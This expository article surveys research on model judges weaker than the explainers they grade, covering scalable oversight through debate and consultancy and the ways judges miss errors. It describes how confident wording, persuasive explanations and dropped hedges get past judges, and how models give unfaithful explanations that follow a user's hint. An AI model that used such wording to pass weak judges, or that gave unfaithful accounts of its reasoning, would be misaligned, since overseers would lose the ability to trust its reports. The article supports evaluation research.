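# Scoring explanations with a judge weaker than the explainer

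## What is being scored, who scores it, and how

A language model can explain its answer to a question, and developers often have a second model, the *judge*, grade either the explanation or the answer with the explanation attached. The model that wrote them is the *explainer*. Often the judge is less capable than the explainer and could not do the task it is grading. Its score then needs outside evidence before anyone can treat it as a fact about the explanation, and what evidence is enough depends on what the judge is scoring.

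### Model judges, and why they are often the weaker party

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the process as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), in which the judge J takes one or more candidate texts and returns a result R, which can be a score, a ranking or a choice of the best candidate. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reward signals for reinforcement learning and the filtering of synthetic training data among the uses of these results, so a judge's mistakes can affect the next model as well as the leaderboard.

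Much of the appeal of model judges is that human annotation is slow and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) identifies four main assumptions behind their use: that they can stand in for human judges, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale easily and that they cost little. Cost also favours small judges over large ones, because a judge that reads every output of a training run processes many tokens. The 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cost between $0.15 and $5.00 per million input tokens in April 2026, a 33-fold range.

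A bigger budget does not always help, because there may be no better model to grade the newest one with. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that evaluators most need cheap grading for newly released models, which are probably better than the judge in some ways. They prove that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, so it disagrees with the judge on 5 questions and scores 95. Model B gets those 80 right and 10 more, so it disagrees on 10 and scores 90, and a flawless model would score 80.

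With real models the damage is smaller but still large. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one. Those models were scored on their answers alone. Adding explanations might help the judge see why the better model is right, or persuade it to accept more wrong answers.

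### Four meanings of "a good explanation"

In an invented example, a user asks a model whether 221 is prime, and the model replies: "221 is prime. It is odd, its digits add up to 5, it does not end in 0 or 5, and dividing it by 7 or by 11 leaves a remainder."

The explanation is not *correct*, although every fact in it is true. It rules out 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 as divisors of 221, but a full check must cover every prime up to the square root of 221, about 14.9. The error is that it leaves out 13, which is a divisor because 13 × 17 = 221.

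The explanation may still be *faithful*, meaning that it reports what drove the model's behaviour. If the model ran these divisions and stopped at 11, the explanation is faithful even though the reasoning is mistaken. It is unfaithful if the model said "prime" because the user had written "I'm fairly sure it's prime", and composed the divisions afterwards. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with "ground-truth argumentation for solving the task at hand". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A model judge that sees only the text cannot rate faithfulness either.

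Whether a reader can *follow* the explanation is also a separate question. Following it takes only school arithmetic, but a reader who never learned that the digit sum tests for divisibility by 3 will not see why the 5 matters. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that an explanation can track a model's decision process and still be too technical for its user to act on.

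Finally, the explanation may *convince*, a property the literature usually calls plausibility. It persuades a reader who never thinks of trying 13, but not one who remembers the square-root rule. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a medical example in which technical vocabulary persuades a lay reader but a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, and a judge weaker than the explainer is often in the lay reader's position. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a court relies on a model's stated reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

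A better reply, "221 is not prime, because 13 × 17 = 221", would be correct, easy to follow and convincing to nearly everyone. It could still be unfaithful if the model had guessed the answer and found the factors later.

### Three scoring procedures

The most direct procedure is to rate the explanation itself against a rubric. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, a much smaller Mistral model and human participants rated explanations of a program that classifies iris flowers. Each judge marked its agreement, from 1 to 5, with five statements such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." All five statements concern the reader's understanding, satisfaction or trust, not whether the explanation is true or matches what the classifier did, so a false explanation, such as one of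 why 221 (13 × 17) is prime, could get a 5 on every statement.

Adding a question about correctness does not necessarily fix this. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5. The study also used an exact check of whether changing the facts an explanation named would get the request approved. The correctness rating separated explanations that passed this check from those that failed with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid item is rated higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) Some mismatch is expected because a reason can be true but useless as advice when a denial has several grounds. But the rating also barely tracked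 the explanations' fidelity, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56.

Asking directly whether the named changes would work was far more informative, and one of the judges, Luna, reached 0.96 on that question. Luna's rating of overall quality reached 0.94, but it fell to 0.89 when the researchers asked for it in a separate call, so some of its strength had come from the outcome question just before it. This fits a wider pattern that Chehbouni and colleagues describe, in which model judges blur criteria that their instructions keep apart, such as fluency and relevance. A rubric score labelled "correctness" may therefore measure something else.

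In another procedure, the judge sees an answer with an explanation and accepts or rejects the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), a stronger model solves a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argues for its solution, and a weaker judge says whether the solution is correct. Test cases or a hidden target grid determine whether the solution is actually correct. The explanation can sway the verdict but is not scored itself, so a right answer with nonsensical reasoning counts as a success.

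Better verdicts also don't show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the highlights would still be a false account of the model's reasoning.

Accept-or-reject verdicts need two numbers. Suppose a judge reads 200 answers, of which 150 are correct:

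| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, 135/150 or 0.90. The *true negative rate* is the share of wrong items that it rejects, 20/50 or 0.40. The *false acceptance rate* is one minus the true negative rate, or 0.60. A single agreement figure hides this high false acceptance rate. This judge is right on 155 of 200 items, or 77.5%, while a judge that accepted everything would be right on 75%.

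The same arithmetic affects real benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where judges compare pairs of chatbot responses, Norman and colleagues found that the best of their 21 judges agreed with human raters 85% of the time. That judge's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51.

The overstatement also depends on the share of answers that are correct. The judge in the table passes 82.5% of the answers when 75% are correct, an overstatement of 7.5 points. If only half were correct and the judge accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it would pass 75% and overstate by 25 points. Dorner and colleagues use these two rates to derive the bias for any mix. Elasky and colleagues give a reason to watch false acceptances in particular when verdicts serve as training rewards: accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning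 is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A high false acceptance rate can mean that the judge fails to see errors or that it accepts answers too readily, and measures from signal detection theory can separate the two.

In the remaining procedure, a *predictor*, usually another model, tries to predict how the explainer will behave on related inputs, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation's score is the gain in accuracy, so the predictor never has to give an opinion of the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses such gains as evidence that explanations are faithful. In the invented case, a predictor that has read the explanation should expect the model to call 247 prime as well, since 247 = 13 × 19 passes the same tests. If the model does, the explanation earns credit despite its bad arithmetic. If the model was only agreeing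 with its user, its answer on 247 will depend on what the next user hints, and the explanation will help the predictor little. The score therefore provides some evidence about faithfulness, which a rating or verdict based on the text alone cannot.

The gain also depends on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), step-by-step explanations raised a weaker reader's accuracy by 0.302 on average and a stronger reader's by 0.149. On at least some of the questions, the stronger reader had less room to improve because it already predicted well without help. So a large gain can reflect a good explanation or a reader whose accuracy was low without one.

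### Scalable oversight, consultancy and debate

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. Researchers look for procedures that let a weaker judge, human or model, give the stronger system accurate feedback.

In *consultancy*, one model argues for one answer to a judge, who can usually question it before deciding. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline to compare with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

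In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers. Each is meant to expose the other's errors, but experiments on whether this makes up for a weak judge have had mixed results.

All of these experiments score answers, and what the scores mean depends on how often the consultant argues for a wrong one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. It also reports an "open" version, which counts only the cases where the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. That choice was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. A judge in the assigned version therefore sees far more wrong answers than it would in ordinary use, and its accuracy there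 is weak evidence of how often it would be right in deployment.

### What makes a judge "weaker"

The *capability gap* is how much better the explainer is than the judge, on a measure that has to be named each time. Experimenters create the gap in several ways:

- They pick a judge with lower benchmark scores. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before judges ranging from GPT-5.2 down to Llama 3.1 8B. Elasky and colleagues instead report how often each model solves the tasks alone: on the grid puzzles, 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.5% for its judge, Gemini 3 Flash.
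- They hide a source text. In the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, the debaters see an article and the judge sees only what they quote from it.
- They withhold tools. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to the arguing model and none to the judge, on grade-school mathematics problems.
- They allow the judge less reasoning. Debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiments think in private before they write, while the judge by default answers straight away.

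Each of these gaps needs a different fix. Imagine four judges who all accept the explanation about 221. The first cannot check the remainders because it has not been shown the number. The second makes mistakes in long division and needs a calculator. The third has to reply at once and might try 13 if it had more time. The fourth does not know how far a primality test has to go, and it will probably accept the explanation even with the number, a calculator and unlimited time. The fourth judge is the closest to a supervisor whose AI system understands the task better than the supervisor does.

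When Kenton and colleagues gave judges the hidden article, every judge did better than under any form of debate or consultancy, even Gemma 7B, the weakest. A hidden-text experiment therefore mainly tests whether the explainer passes on evidence that the judge could have used by itself. Letting judges reason step by step before answering either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy, so taking reasoning away from a judge may not weaken it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better arguments from the stronger model.

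Benchmark scores cover more abilities, but they predict performance on a particular task only loosely. In Norman and colleagues' comparison of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures objective correctness. A judge can also score below the explainer on every benchmark and still know the answer. Carro and colleagues asked their model judges for a verdict before any debate, and judges that had been given no suggested belief on the topic were right 79.6% of the time. The rate at which a model solves problems alone is closer to the task, but it measures how well the model produces solutions, and a judge only has to check one, which may be easier. These measures can't be converted into one another, so a result about judges that lack access to an article is weak evidence about judges that have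 read everything but cannot solve the problem.

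## Errors a weaker judge cannot see

Judges can reach the same false acceptance rate in different ways. For example, a set of 100 wrong answers about which numbers are prime might include 60 in which the explainer made a division error and 40 in which it stopped dividing too early, as in the incorrect explanation of why 221 is prime. Three judges could each accept 40 of the 100.

One judge makes *random errors* and has a 40% chance of accepting any wrong answer. Taking the majority verdict of five tries lowers that to about 32%, and more tries lower it further. Another judge is *lenient*. It has some doubt about most of the wrong answers but rejects only when the doubt is strong. Telling it to be stricter would make it accept fewer wrong answers but also reject some correct ones. The third judge has a *blind spot*, a kind of error it systematically misses. It catches every division error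 but accepts every check that stopped too early, because it does not know how far a check has to go. Asking it again won't help, and telling it to be strict will mostly make it reject correct answers.

To tell these judges apart, an evaluator has to sort their mistakes by kind, which requires ground-truth labels and checking what went wrong in each answer. A blind spot also makes the 40% figure a poor predictor of how often the judge will accept the next explainer's wrong answers. If a new model divides flawlessly but still stops too early, the judge with the blind spot will accept all of its wrong answers, while the judge with random errors will still accept about 40%.

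### Whether a judge must know the answer

A judge that doesn't know the answer to a question can easily miss errors in a response to it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compare such a judge to a student who grades an exam without an answer key after failing to answer its questions. To test the comparison, they collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Financial analysts labelled each response with a human-written solution to refer to. They marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong, so the labels cover the reasoning as well as the final answer.

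Five of the models then served as judges. Each judge's answer was the majority of its five verdicts, which removes some of the random error. In one task, the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. The table gives Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the analysts' labels (0 is chance agreement).

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
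|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it had got wrong. An average over all questions hides this if the judge can answer most of them.

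Giving the judges a human-written solution closed much of the gap, and could make a weak judge score higher than a strong one. When the judges marked responses one at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with the human solution scored 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it could not. GPT-4o, with its own answer as the reference, scored 0.52 and 0.13. Some of this gain probably arose because the analysts had worked from the same solutions that the judges received.

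The reference has to be right, though. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 calculated the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 and concluded that its corners lie on a line. Judges with a wrong reference rejected many correct responses, and a slightly wrong reference could make their judgments worse than an unrelated reference or none at all. Who had written the reference mattered much less. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as human ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. But it may be hard to find someone who can confirm them when the explainer is better than everyone available to check it.

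Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, start from similar data and reach a different conclusion. Eleven judges marked answers that three other models had given on 21 tasks. Here too the judges looked far better on questions they could answer themselves. On the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 on those questions and 33 on the rest. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted.)

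Lin and colleagues trace much of that gap to leniency. On MMLU-Pro the judges passed more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points. When a judge can answer a question, the other model has often got it right as well, and a judge that accepts nearly everything will score well on such questions without using what it knows. To remove this effect, they recorded three facts about each question: whether the judge answered it correctly (G), whether the judge gave the right verdict on the other model's answer (J), and whether that answer was correct (A). They then computed a partial correlation:

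r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) · (1 − r(J,A)²)]

This correlation measures the link between answering and judging after removing the linear influence of A. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset and never reached 0.5. When the judges received their own answers as references, it rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lin and colleagues mostly used judges that were stronger, not weaker, than the models they judged, and a judge may notice a weak model's mistakes without having solved the problem itself. A lenient judge also accepts most correct answers regardless of what it knows, so its knowledge can matter mainly for wrong answers. A correlation over all answers dilutes that effect.

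A judge may also know the right answer but not use it. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves. Giving the judge its own answer pushes it to compare the two answers, which would explain why the correlation rises.

The same step makes the verdict depend on the judge's own mistakes. In the table above, GPT-4o's agreement on questions it had answered wrongly fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it had its own answer to compare with. Lin and colleagues found that the method beat ordinary prompting on MMLU-Pro only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. The method is a doubtful remedy when the judge is much weaker than the explainer, because the explainer is more often right when the two disagree.

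### Stronger explainers make errors that are harder to see

A judge that doesn't know the answer can still reject a bad explanation if something in the text reveals the error. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, provide the most detailed evidence on when this happens. They used each of 15 models as both explainer and judge: GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning.

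Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The researchers drew eight of these for judging, four correct and four wrong where possible. The judge read the problem and one solution, reasoned step by step, and accepted or rejected the solution without an answer key. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct, so these are scores of answers with explanations rather than explanations alone. The capability gap is the difference in pass rate, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. A problem's difficulty is the average pass rate on it across models.

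The true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that a judge rejects, fell steeply as explainers got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The true positive rate, the share of correct solutions that a judge accepts, was mostly above 0.7 and moved towards 1 as explainers improved. The pattern appeared in all three domains and for nearly all judges.

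Harder problems are an unlikely cause. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between the true negative rate and difficulty on problems that every explainer had got wrong at least once. Their explanation is that weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while a strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, as in the explanation of 221. When another model searched the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those by stronger explainers. This fits their explanation, but the counts also come from a model judge, and a correlation across explainers does not show what a given judge reacted to.

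Judges rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and saw that the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Without being prompted, these judges were doing roughly what Lin and colleagues recommend, but a poor solver's reference is often wrong.

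A more capable judge helped on some problems and hardly at all on others. Zhou and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, for which 0.5 is chance:

- On problems of medium difficulty, where 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's own pass rate, with a correlation above 0.9.
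- On easy problems, where 80% to 90% succeeded, it rose steadily until the judge's pass rate reached about 0.9, and then small gains in the judge's ability brought large gains in accuracy.
- On hard problems, where 10% to 30% succeeded, accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 0.65 and in the other two domains it stayed flat. On hard problems in natural language reasoning it was below chance.

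Using a better judge may help little when the explainer is strong or the problem is hard. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter solutions to math problems, keeping only those the judge accepted. For strong explainers, filtering with either judge raised the share of correct solutions by at most about 10 percentage points. The two judges performed similarly because both missed most of the errors. Filtering helped weaker explainers much more. On one group of fairly easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

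The models in this study came out in 2024 and 2025. Current models solve many of the problems they could not, so a figure such as 0.17 is a poor guide to how a judge in use today would perform. The boundaries between easy and hard problems have also moved, because they depend on what those 15 models could solve. There is some reason to expect the fall in error detection to persist, since Zhou and colleagues also found it with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, and with Qwen3-235B, which is several times larger than the models in the main experiment. But the argument would be stronger with a judge and an explainer from 2026 and problems hard enough that both still make mistakes.

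### A good record and confident wording

An older experiment shows how often a judge can be wrong when an unreliable model is right. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two step-by-step solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. Again the researchers scored the final answers, although the judges saw the reasoning. When only one solution was correct, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. If it came from the generally better model, accuracy was sometimes close to 100%. If it came from the generally weaker model, accuracy was often below 20%, compared with 25% for choosing among the four verdicts at random.

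Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models write in a way that judges find convincing. They trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from word frequencies or from sequences of parts of speech, and these were right 70% to 75% of the time without checking the reasoning. Verdicts are therefore correlated with style, but this doesn't establish that style caused them, since solutions that look competent are also more often correct. A judge may also accept a better model's mistake because it would have made the same one.

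Despite the bias, the judges could still rank models well. The large judges consistently picked the better model of a pair, and the small ones did so for over 90% of pairs. A leaderboard can therefore be in the right order even though its judge is unreliable on the answers a strong model gets wrong, which are the ones that matter for certifying a single explanation.

Small changes of wording can also get past a judge. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), judges scored single claims against the evidence for them, rather than answers or whole explanations. The researchers made two kinds of edit to the claims. A *scope* edit widens what a claim covers, so a method that "may improve performance in this basin" becomes one that may do so in all basins. A *strength* edit states the claim more strongly without widening it, so the method now "substantially and consistently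 improves" performance. Three people read each pair without knowing which version was edited, and the researchers kept an edit only if most of the three agreed that it took the claim beyond the evidence. That left 116 scope edits and 130 strength edits.

Seven judges graded the original and edited claims on a scale, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts. They chose the cut-off so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits, such as a change of format or word order. Without this condition, a judge whose verdicts changed at random would look sensitive.

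The flip rate is the share of edits that change the verdict. A perfect judge would have a flip rate of 1 for scope and strength edits and 0 for harmless ones. The averages, weighted by the number of edits of each type, were 0.383 for scope, 0.262 for strength and 0.055 for harmless edits. So the judges missed most scope changes and nearly three-quarters of strength changes. All seven judges changed their verdicts less often for strength edits than for scope edits. Strengthening a quantifier changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed 21%.

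People did not find strength edits harder to see than scope edits. The annotators agreed with one another on 89% of comparisons for strength edits and 90% for scope edits. Chen and colleagues did not set up a capability gap, so their result concerns model judges in general and doesn't show whether weaker ones do worse. The result still matters for scoring explanations, because an explainer can drop a "probably" from its reasoning and most of these judges' verdicts would stay the same.

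### Errors that judge and explainer share

Two models' accuracy scores don't determine how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose a judge can answer 70 of 100 questions and an explainer can answer 90. If their errors are unrelated, the judge will know the right answer to about 7 of the 10 questions that the explainer gets wrong, but if the explainer fails only where the judge also fails, the judge will know none of them.

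Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the overlap. They start from an existing formula called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. The expected share is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates, which in the example is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. With unrelated errors, c_obs is also 0.66 and k is 0. If all the explainer's errors fall on questions the judge also gets wrong, c_obs is 0.80 and k is about 0.41.

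Their own measure, CAPA, keeps this structure but uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer option and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The second change is useful for thinking about judges, because a judge that would make a different mistake may at least notice that the explainer's answer differs from its own. If it would make the same mistake, solving the problem again only confirms the error.

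Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, with no answer key. The researchers computed similarity from the same questions in multiple-choice form. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

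The relation held after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. It was stronger for the smaller judges, at 0.60 or higher for the five with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.45 or lower for the four larger ones.

These correlations do not show which verdicts were wrong. At a given accuracy, a similar model can get a higher score because the judge accepts more of its mistakes or rejects fewer of its correct answers. The control for accuracy is also imperfect, because accuracy was measured on multiple-choice questions while the judges saw free text. Shared wrong answers are still a plausible cause and may also contribute to the earlier results. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, the pair with the true negative rate of 0.17, belong to the same family, though Zhou and colleagues saw the rate fall across families too.

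Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which may weaken the case for using one frontier model to check another. The implication is less clear for a judge much weaker than the explainer, because models that differ greatly in ability are usually less similar. But a weaker judge that makes different mistakes from the explainer should be more useful than one that knows only part of what the explainer knows. Goel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. When they fine-tuned strong models on labels from weak ones, in 12 pairs, the strong models gained more on tasks where the two models in a pair differed more.

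Using a judge from a different developer than the explainer's is a sensible precaution. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lu and colleagues that found such cross-family checking particularly effective. It can still fail, because the favouritism that Goel and colleagues measured extends to similar models from other families.

### When checking is easier than solving

Many problems are much easier to check than to solve, and for those the judge doesn't need to be as capable as the explainer. Multiplying 13 by 17 takes less skill than factoring 221, and the difference is enormous for a number with hundreds of digits. Zhou and colleagues' examples include factoring and convex optimisation, where a solver can attach a dual certificate, a second set of numbers that lets a reader confirm that no better solution exists. A program that checks formal proofs is an extreme case of a weak judge.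 It may be unable to find any interesting proof, yet it can verify one by a far more capable author, as long as someone has stated the theorem correctly.

In all these cases, the explainer supplies a certificate, the judge can carry out every step needed to check it, and the claim must be true if the certificate passes. The explanation that 221 is prime meets the second requirement but not the third, because a weak judge can confirm each remainder but the remainders do not prove the claim. The explanation "221 is not prime, because 13 × 17 = 221" meets all three. The advantage therefore depends on the claim and the form of the explanation, not only on the subject. It is smallest when the error is an omission, which is also the kind of error that Zhou and colleagues found in the work of strong explainers.

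Most explanations have no such certificate. A medical explanation may be accurate in every sentence but omit the one test result that points to another disease. No amount of checking the text will reveal the omission, because a judge would need to know which results to expect.

Model judges also fail to use the advantage of checking over solving where it exists. A judge can reject a solution by finding one wrong step that the answer depends on. Yet Stephan and colleagues' judges had the most trouble when both solutions were wrong, while they recognised pairs of correct solutions more than 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues observed that judges tend to solve the problem again, which loses the advantage because such a judge can check only about as well as it can solve.

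Still, a judge may be able to check some answers to questions it can't solve itself. When Llama 3.3 70B had answered a question wrongly, its kappa on Krumdick and colleagues' pairs was still 0.39, well above chance. In Zhou and colleagues' study, many judges were good at catching weak explainers' errors. A correct reference answer makes checking easier than solving, because the judge only has to compare the two answers. A critic might similarly help the judge find omissions, for example by telling it to try dividing 221 by 13.

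## How an explanation makes a judge readier to accept

An explanation comes from the explainer and, like a consultant's speech, argues for one answer, whereas a correct reference answer or a hint to try dividing 221 by 13 gives the judge information from outside the explainer. Reading an explanation might help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones, or it might just lead the judge to accept more of both. A judge that accepts too readily may only need a stricter standard, but one that can't tell the answers apart needs more knowledge or better evidence.

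### Leniency and poor discrimination

Signal detection theory, which began in the study of perception, provides a measure of each of these problems. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that it applies to any area of psychology in which people must distinguish two types of stimuli. For a judge, the two types are correct and wrong answers. Accepting a correct answer is a *hit* and accepting a wrong one is a *false alarm*, so the hit rate is the true positive rate and the false alarm rate is the false acceptance rate.

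The theory assumes that every answer gives the judge an impression of how correct it looks, somewhere on a single scale. The impressions from correct answers form a bell curve, and those from wrong answers form an overlapping bell curve of the same width, lower on the scale. The judge accepts an answer if the impression lies above a cut-off. *Discriminability*, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. At c = 0 the judge is as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a correct one, and a negative c means it leans towards accepting.

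Nobody can observe these curves directly, but two rejection rates are enough to work out d′ and c. CRR, the correct rejection rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects (the true negative rate). IRR, the incorrect rejection rate, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. The centre for wrong answers lies d′/2 below the midpoint and the centre for correct answers lies d′/2 above it, which gives

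z(CRR) = c + d′/2 and z(IRR) = c − d′/2.

Subtracting one from the other, and then averaging them, gives

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR) and c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)].

The judge in the earlier example of 200 answers rejected 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, so its d′ is 1.03 and its c is −0.77. Suppose another judge also rejects 40% of the wrong answers, but 35% of the correct ones. Both have a false acceptance rate of 0.60, but the first judge is mostly lenient, while the second, with a d′ of only 0.13, can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. If each moved its cut-off until it rejected 70% of the wrong answers, the first would reject 31% of the correct answers and the second 65%.

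In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) catalogued 12 biases of model judges, including a preference for longer responses and trust in invented citations. They tested for most of them by editing a response or the instructions in a way that should not affect the verdict, then checking whether it changed. To tell whether a judge has moved its cut-off for accepting answers or become worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, researchers also need to know which answers were correct.

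### The same answers with and without explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured both numbers while keeping the answers fixed. Their 14 judges were models that take images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted the upper two labels as acceptance. GPT-5.4 mini had written the answers, of which 84 were correct and 96 wrong, as well as the explanations. The researchers scored the answers, not the explanations, which came in five kinds:

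- Plain explanations justified the answer in 80 to 100 words.
- Step-by-step explanations were the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer.
- Persuasive explanations reworked that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as compliments or threats.
- Vacuous explanations used generic phrases about "key visual elements" that would fit any image.
- Mismatched explanations gave the reasoning for a different question in the same field.

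The table shows the average rejection rates of the 14 judges. The values of c and d′ come from putting those averages into the formulas.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (CRR) | Correct answers rejected (IRR) | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.84 | 0.61 |
| Step-by-step | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.88 | 0.62 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.84 | 0.62 |
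| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | −0.39 | 0.56 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Without an explanation, z(0.424) is −0.192 and z(0.233) is −0.729, so their average, c, is −0.46 and their difference, d′, is 0.54. With a plain explanation, the z values are −0.533 and −1.146, so c drops to −0.84 while d′ barely changes. Figures computed from averages can mislead because z is not linear, so Cai and colleagues also calculated the changes for each judge. For plain explanations, c fell by an average of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50), and d′ changed by an average of +0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26). The move towards acceptance is therefore well established. The evidence on discrimination is weaker, because the interval includes a fall of 0.16, which would be a sizeable loss for judges that start at around 0.5.

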